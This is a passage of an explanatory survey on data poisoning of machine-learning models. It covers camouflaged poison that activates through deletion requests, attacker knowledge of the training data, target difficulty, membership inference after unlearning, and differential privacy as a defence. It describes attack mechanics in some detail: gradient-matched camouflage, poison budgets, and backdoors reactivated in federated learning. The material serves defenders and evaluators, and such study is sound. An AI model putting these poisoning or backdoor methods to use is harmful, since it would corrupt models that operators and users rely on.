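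Providers can also check which protected subjects a request puts at risk and repair them afterwards. On one of the two models, the repair raised the targets' average score from 0.42 to 0.78, compared with 0.84 before the attack. But it also brought back some of the knowledge that the provider was supposed to remove.

### Poison that stays hidden until a deletion

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) introduced camouflaged poisoning, which also relies on deletion requests but requires the attacker to know much more. The attacker contributes poison images that would make the model misclassify one chosen target image, along with camouflage images that cancel that effect. The model behaves normally after training, but the poison takes effect when the attacker requests deletion of the camouflage images and the model unlearns them.

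Exact retraining makes Ma and colleagues' attack harmless, but it doesn't stop this one, because retraining on the clean data and the poison produces the model the attacker planned for.

In one special case, the attacker can prepare the camouflage without knowing any of the clean data. If there are two categories and the training error is linear in the model's score, a copy of each poisoned image with the opposite label cancels it exactly, because the two gradients add up to zero whatever the parameters or the other data in the pool. But the operator can easily find identical images with opposite labels, and the method doesn't extend to ordinary neural networks.

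For neural networks, the attacker first needs a model trained on the clean data and the poison together. The attacker then alters the camouflage images slightly so that their average gradient points in the same direction as the gradient for classifying the target correctly:

average gradient of the camouflage images ≈ gradient of the error on the target with its correct label.

Training on the camouflage then pushes the model back towards the right answer. Di and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the target image and the victim's architecture and can obtain gradients from a trained model, for instance by having the training dataset. They say the attack isn't black-box, but report that it can transfer to a different architecture.

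On CIFAR-10, the attack used about 300 poison and 300 camouflage images. When the poison worked, the camouflage hid it at least 70% of the time on four of six networks and about 30% of the time on the other two. According to *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, later researchers extended the idea to federated learning, where camouflage suppresses a backdoor until deletion requests reactivate it.

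Di and colleagues argue that even a low success rate is a serious threat, because the attacker can prepare several versions in private and submit one that works. If each version has a 20% chance, ten attempts give about a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. The argument assumes that success on the attacker's own model predicts success on the victim's. In Suciu and colleagues' malware test, a partly informed attacker succeeded far less often on the victim's model than on the attacker's own. The success rate of camouflaged poisoning may fall as much or more, because the poison and the camouflage both have to work on the victim's model. Di and colleagues didn't vary the known fraction, so how far it would fall at p = 0.1 is unknown.

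## Comparing studies and deciding whether data secrecy protects

To estimate how much keeping a dataset private helps, an operator has to combine results from different studies, which is easy to get wrong. In the malware test by Suciu and colleagues, an attacker who knew a tenth of the training apps succeeded 27% of the time, which is 54% of the success rate with full knowledge. In the CIFAR-10 test by Ma and colleagues, an attacker who knew a tenth of the images did 91% of the damage done with full knowledge against negative gradient unlearning. These results alone don't show that attackers who misuse deletion need less knowledge than attackers who poison, because the two tests used different data and measured different outcomes.

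These steps help to check such a conclusion:

1. Compare what the attackers wanted, down to the target and the wrong label.
2. Compare their budgets, both as a number of examples and as a share of the training set.
3. Compare what they knew about the model and whether they could query or read it.
4. Compare the datasets, the victims' models and how the victims trained them.
5. Check that p means the same thing in both studies, and that the evaluators chose the known examples in the same way.
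6. Work out the recovered share R(p), or its limits, and set it beside the raw damage.
7. Look for results over several random subsets of known data and several targets.

If the studies differ in any of the first four steps, that could explain the results just as well as p does, and here they differ in all four. The malware attacker wanted the detector to mislabel one app, could add up to 425 apps (0.5%), and knew the detector's features and learning algorithm. The CIFAR-10 attacker wanted to lower overall accuracy, contributed 100 images (0.2%), and knew nothing about the model. The malware victim trained a linear classifier on apps, while the CIFAR-10 victim trained a neural network on images.

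The known fraction means much the same in both studies, although a tenth is 8,514 apps in one and 5,000 images in the other. R(0.1) is about 0.21 for the malware attack and between 0.79 and 0.91 for the deletion attack, so the gap is wider than it appears from the raw shares. But no evidence links the gap to deletion. To test for a link, somebody would have to run both attacks on the same CIFAR-10 model with the same random subsets. Suciu and colleagues tested their attack on CIFAR-10, but only with attackers who knew at least 70% of the images.

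Comparisons within one experiment are much more reliable, but the raw damage and the share of full damage can still favor different unlearning methods. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, an attacker who knew a tenth of CIFAR-10 lowered the model's accuracy by 25.2 points under second-order unlearning and 20.6 points under first-order unlearning, so an operator who expects such an attacker would prefer the first-order method. But that attacker did only 78% as much damage as one who knew all the data under the second-order method, compared with 94% under the first-order method, so hiding the data seems to help more with the second-order method.

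The table applies the steps to four studies.

| Study | Attacker's goal | Budget | Knowledge tested | Valid comparison | Invalid comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Make Lasso select an irrelevant feature | As many poison rows as it takes | 0% to 100% of the rows | Any two levels on one dataset | Numbers of poison rows on different datasets |
| Suciu and colleagues, malware | Get one malicious app labelled harmless | 425 apps | 10% or 100% of the training apps, or other apps from the same source | 10% with 100%, or with 8,514 other apps | Malware at 10% with images at 70% |
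| Ma and colleagues | Lower accuracy through deletion | About 0.2% of the training set, or more with a proxy | 1% to 10%, 100%, or a proxy | 10% with 100%, for one dataset and unlearning method | A proxy with any known fraction |
| Kurita and colleagues | Make a trigger word turn negative reviews positive | The whole pre-trained model | All of the victim's data, or a proxy | Full knowledge with a proxy, for one victim | A proxy with partial knowledge, which they didn't test |

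Readers can easily make the invalid comparison in the first row by accident. Deng and colleagues set Lasso's penalty λ to 9.35 for the smokers' genes and to 1,000 for the digits. A feature with a score of zero takes about λ poison rows, so the two curves are on different scales and only their shapes can be compared.

### Errors to look for

Ma and colleagues present their test with plain digits as a way to explore the lower bound of their attack. But plain digits are a rich proxy, which still gives the attacker some knowledge, and an attacker with a poorer proxy might have done less damage.

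When an evaluator tests each level of knowledge on a different dataset, as in that study, they can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of the dataset. The same problem arises when p and the attacker's control increase together, as in Fang and colleagues' tests with more compromised devices.

Success on the attacker's own stand-in model is also a poor measure. In the malware test at p = 0.1, the stand-in overstated both how successful and how noticeable the attack would be. The poison lowered the stand-in's general performance by about 10%, but lowered that of the victim's detector by only about 1%.

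### Easy and hard targets

Two tests can also differ because they attack different targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how much this matters for gradient matching, an attack that slightly alters training images to make the model misclassify one chosen image. They tried to make the model assign each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes to each of the nine other categories, with 1% of the training images poisoned. They ran each of the 900 attacks eight times.

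The average success rate was 78.94%. But 58.67% of the attacks worked all eight times, and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time. The attacker knew all the clean training data in every case, so none of this variation is due to p.

Images that a model struggles to classify are usually easier to attack. Xu and colleagues trained clean models from 100 random starting points and recorded how often each test image got the right label during training. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 plane images that the models classified most reliably, and 93.83% of the time on the 50 they classified least reliably.

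A careless choice of targets could therefore hide an effect of p. Suppose knowing only a tenth of the data halved the attack's success rate on every image. If an evaluator tested that attacker on the easy planes and a fully informed attacker on the hard ones, both would succeed about 47% of the time, and p would seem to have no effect. If both attackers had full knowledge, the same choice of targets would produce a gap of 47 points, which a reader could mistake for an effect of p.

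Choosing targets at random causes a milder version of the same problem. The success rates of the 900 attacks have a standard deviation of roughly 0.3. If an evaluator picks 20 random targets for one level of p and 20 others for another, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.1 even when p has no effect. Using the same targets at every level removes most of this noise.

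Comparisons should also keep the attacker's target label the same. For ships, the average success rate was 67% with the hardest wrong label and 93% with the easiest. In the image test by Suciu and colleagues, the attacker aimed for whichever label its own classifier ranked second. Different training data may change which label ranks second, so changing p may also have changed the target.

Some targets can't be used to measure the effect of p because the clean model already gives them the label the attacker wants. They count as successes at every p, even without an attack. Xu and colleagues found this in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label, and left these out of one analysis. A large poisoning budget can also hide the effect of p, by making almost every attack succeed. With 1% of the training images poisoned, attacks succeeded 99% of the time on the easy images of dogs and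 96% on the hard ones. With 0.1% poisoned, they succeeded 66% of the time on the easy images and 26% on the hard ones.

Xu and colleagues propose a measure of how difficult a target is to attack, but it isn't reliable enough for evaluators to correct for difficulty with it alone. On CIFAR-10 it separates the easiest targets from the hardest well, but among 200 randomly chosen images from one category, its correlation with gradient matching's success was only −0.14. On Tiny-ImageNet it didn't predict success consistently. Xu and colleagues recommend that evaluators report success on the hardest targets. Operators should also look at success on easy targets, because an attacker who can choose a target will choose an easy one.

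### Can training data work like a secret key?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Kurita and colleagues cite him when they call it poor practice to rely on secrecy for defence. In their view, an attack that works well with full knowledge of the data is a serious threat even if a real attacker might know less.

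Deng and colleagues think that hidden data can meet Kerckhoffs's standard. Their attacker lacks only the sample, which is random in the same way as a key, and their Lasso theorem shows that not knowing it can be decisive. The secrecy can also be realistic, because secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic protocols, lets participants train a model together while each sees only their own data. If the operator of such a system insisted on a defence that works at p = 1, they might sacrifice accuracy to stop an attacker who doesn't exist. Deng and colleagues add that operators, who often neglect their contributors' privacy, would gain a selfish reason to protect it.

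The best objection is that training data are harder to protect than a cryptographic key. Few people need to hold a key, and its owner can replace it in seconds. In the animal pool, 500 people each hold part of the data, and the finished model reveals some information about it. The operator may not notice a leak and can't replace 50,000 photographs after one. Kurita and colleagues also point out that victims often train on public datasets, in which case p is 1 from the start. Secrecy is also little use against an attacker with a good substitute. In their tests with the victim's usual training settings, almost every attack worked when the attacker used reviews from another website.

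A defender of secrecy can reply that secret training data, unlike most cryptographic keys, may still offer protection after part of it leaks. In the gene datasets, an attacker who had seen half of the patients' data couldn't identify the most vulnerable gene.

Suciu and colleagues describe a defence that relied on secrecy and failed. RONI, short for "reject on negative impact", compares models trained with and without each suspicious example and discards the example if it does too much harm. According to Suciu and colleagues, RONI assumes that the training set is secret, but attackers can get past it even when the set stays secret. Each of their poison examples does little harm alone, so testing examples one at a time misses them. RONI stopped none of the 97 malware attacks on which it finished running.

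The experiment doesn't quite support the argument, because it shows only that RONI fails against an attacker with full knowledge (p = 1). RONI would probably miss a less informed attacker's poison too, since its weakness doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, but the experiment doesn't test this. Secrecy did reduce the harm in the same study's tests without a defence. But even an attacker with none of the victim's apps, only others from the same source, succeeded about one time in five, a rate few operators would accept.

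Much of the dispute depends on which attacks the operator expects. Secrecy can stop an attacker who has to find an accidental weak point in one particular sample, but it does little against one who needs only averages, a rare trigger or a similar public dataset. An operator can't choose which kind of attacker to face, so it makes sense to keep the data private but choose the other defences assuming the attacker has read the data.

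An operator who wants a real key can train on a secret random subsample, as in Blanc and Valiant's theorem, and draw a new subsample for every training run. However, the theorem's guarantee requires a pool of data far larger than the subsample.

### How the known fraction rises

An estimate of p that was correct when it was made can later become too low. Contributors may publish photographs they had kept private, and an outsider can already collect about 70% of iNaturalist's training photos. Insiders, such as the dishonest developer in Ma and colleagues' threat model, can leak the rest.

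Attackers can also use the model to learn about its training data through membership inference, in which an attacker who already has an example works out whether the model trained on it. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dual-View Inference Attack* that deletion requests make this easier. Their attacker asks for 5% of the training data to be removed, then compares the model's confidence in the correct label before and after. The confidence hardly changes for images still in the training set, because the model has memorised them, but shifts more for images it was never trained on.

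On CIFAR-10, this comparison reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94, where guessing gives 0.5. The same method reached 0.84 when it used only the original model's confidence. These models had memorised their data unusually well, with 100% accuracy on the training images and about 81% on new ones. A model that memorises less would probably reveal less. The attacker also had to know the model's architecture and how the operator trained it.

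Fu and colleagues found a similar effect in 2026. An existing attack recognised 80% of the retained CIFAR-10 images as training images before a deletion, and more than 90% after the operator had retrained without the deleted ones. These percentages don't account for false alarms, so an attack that labelled every image a training image would score 100%. Their own attack sorts images into retained, deleted and never seen. In its main tests it sorted 57% to 96% of them correctly, depending on the dataset and the unlearning method, compared with a third for guessing.

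An operator choosing between full retraining and approximate unlearning faces a tradeoff. Full retraining makes Ma and colleagues' attack harmless, but Xue and colleagues found that it generally exposed the remaining data more.

Even an accurate test gives the attacker only a rough list. Suppose an attacker has downloaded 100,000 animal photographs, of which 5,000 are in the operator's pool, and the test is right 94% of the time both for photographs in the pool and for those outside it. It flags 4,700 of the 5,000 but also 5,700 of the other 95,000, so fewer than half of the flagged photographs are really in the pool. The attacker already had all 5,000, so strictly speaking p was 0.1 before the test, but the test gives the attacker a much better idea of which ones they are.

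Data extraction goes further, because the attacker recovers examples they didn't have, as in the deletion-request attack that Cohen and colleagues published in 2026.

Anything an attacker learns from a finished model comes too late to poison that model, but it may help poison the next one. An operator who retrains regularly should therefore estimate p as of the last day contributors can add data to the next training run.

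### Protection that does not depend on secrecy

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can influence training, usually because the operator adds random noise. In its simplest form, it requires that for any dataset, any example and any possible outcome of training,

probability of the outcome with the example ≤ e^ε × probability without it,

and the same with the two sides exchanged. Here ε is a privacy parameter that the operator chooses, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. If an attacker adds k examples, the factor applies k times and becomes e^(kε).

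Cinà and colleagues list differential privacy among the defences against poisoning for this reason. Its protection doesn't depend on secrecy, because the inequality holds for every dataset and every added example, including those an attacker would pick after reading the whole pool. Deng and colleagues note that it holds even if the attacker selects the entire training set. An attacker who knows more of the data may get closer to the limit set by the inequality but can't exceed it.

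The limit is only useful if kε is small. Suppose the model would misclassify a certain image 1% of the time without an attack, and the attacker contributes 100 images. With ε = 0.01, the attacker can raise that rate to at most 2.7%. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000 times the original rate, which is far above 100%, so the guarantee provides no protection. The attack might still fail, but the operator would have to test it to find out.

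Strong privacy can also greatly reduce accuracy. When Xue and colleagues trained with differential privacy, their membership inference attack fell to between 0.49 and 0.54, no better than guessing, but the models lost 33 to 43 points of accuracy. They report only one noise level, so a more carefully chosen level might reduce accuracy less. Fu and colleagues got a better balance between accuracy and privacy from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Dropout makes it harder to find out what is in the dataset, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on what an attacker can do with that knowledge.

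Private training also doesn't cover changes the operator makes to the model afterwards. To defend against Ma and colleagues' attack, for example, the operator would have to limit the unlearning update separately.

### What to report for a defence

Anyone who proposes a defence should report how much damage remains at p = 0, at a plausible p and at p = 1, with the same victim, budget and targets each time. For p = 0, they should say what other data the attacker has. They can base the plausible value on how many users might collude, then raise it to allow for leaks and inference. They should test several random subsets of that size. The attacker should know about the defence at all three levels. Cinà and colleagues warn that many defences still need testing against attacks designed to get around them.

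Suppose an attack on the animal pool costs the undefended model 6 points of accuracy at p = 0, 12 at p = 0.1 and 30 at p = 1, and the operator is considering two defences:

| | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| Defence A | 5 | 6 | 28 |
| Defence B | 5 | 9 | 10 |

At p = 0.1, the loss under defence A is three points lower than under defence B, but A's success depends almost entirely on the other photographs staying private. A leak would raise the loss from 6 points to 28 under A, and by one point under B. B is the better choice unless the operator is very sure the photographs will stay private, or B lowers the model's ordinary accuracy much more than A does.
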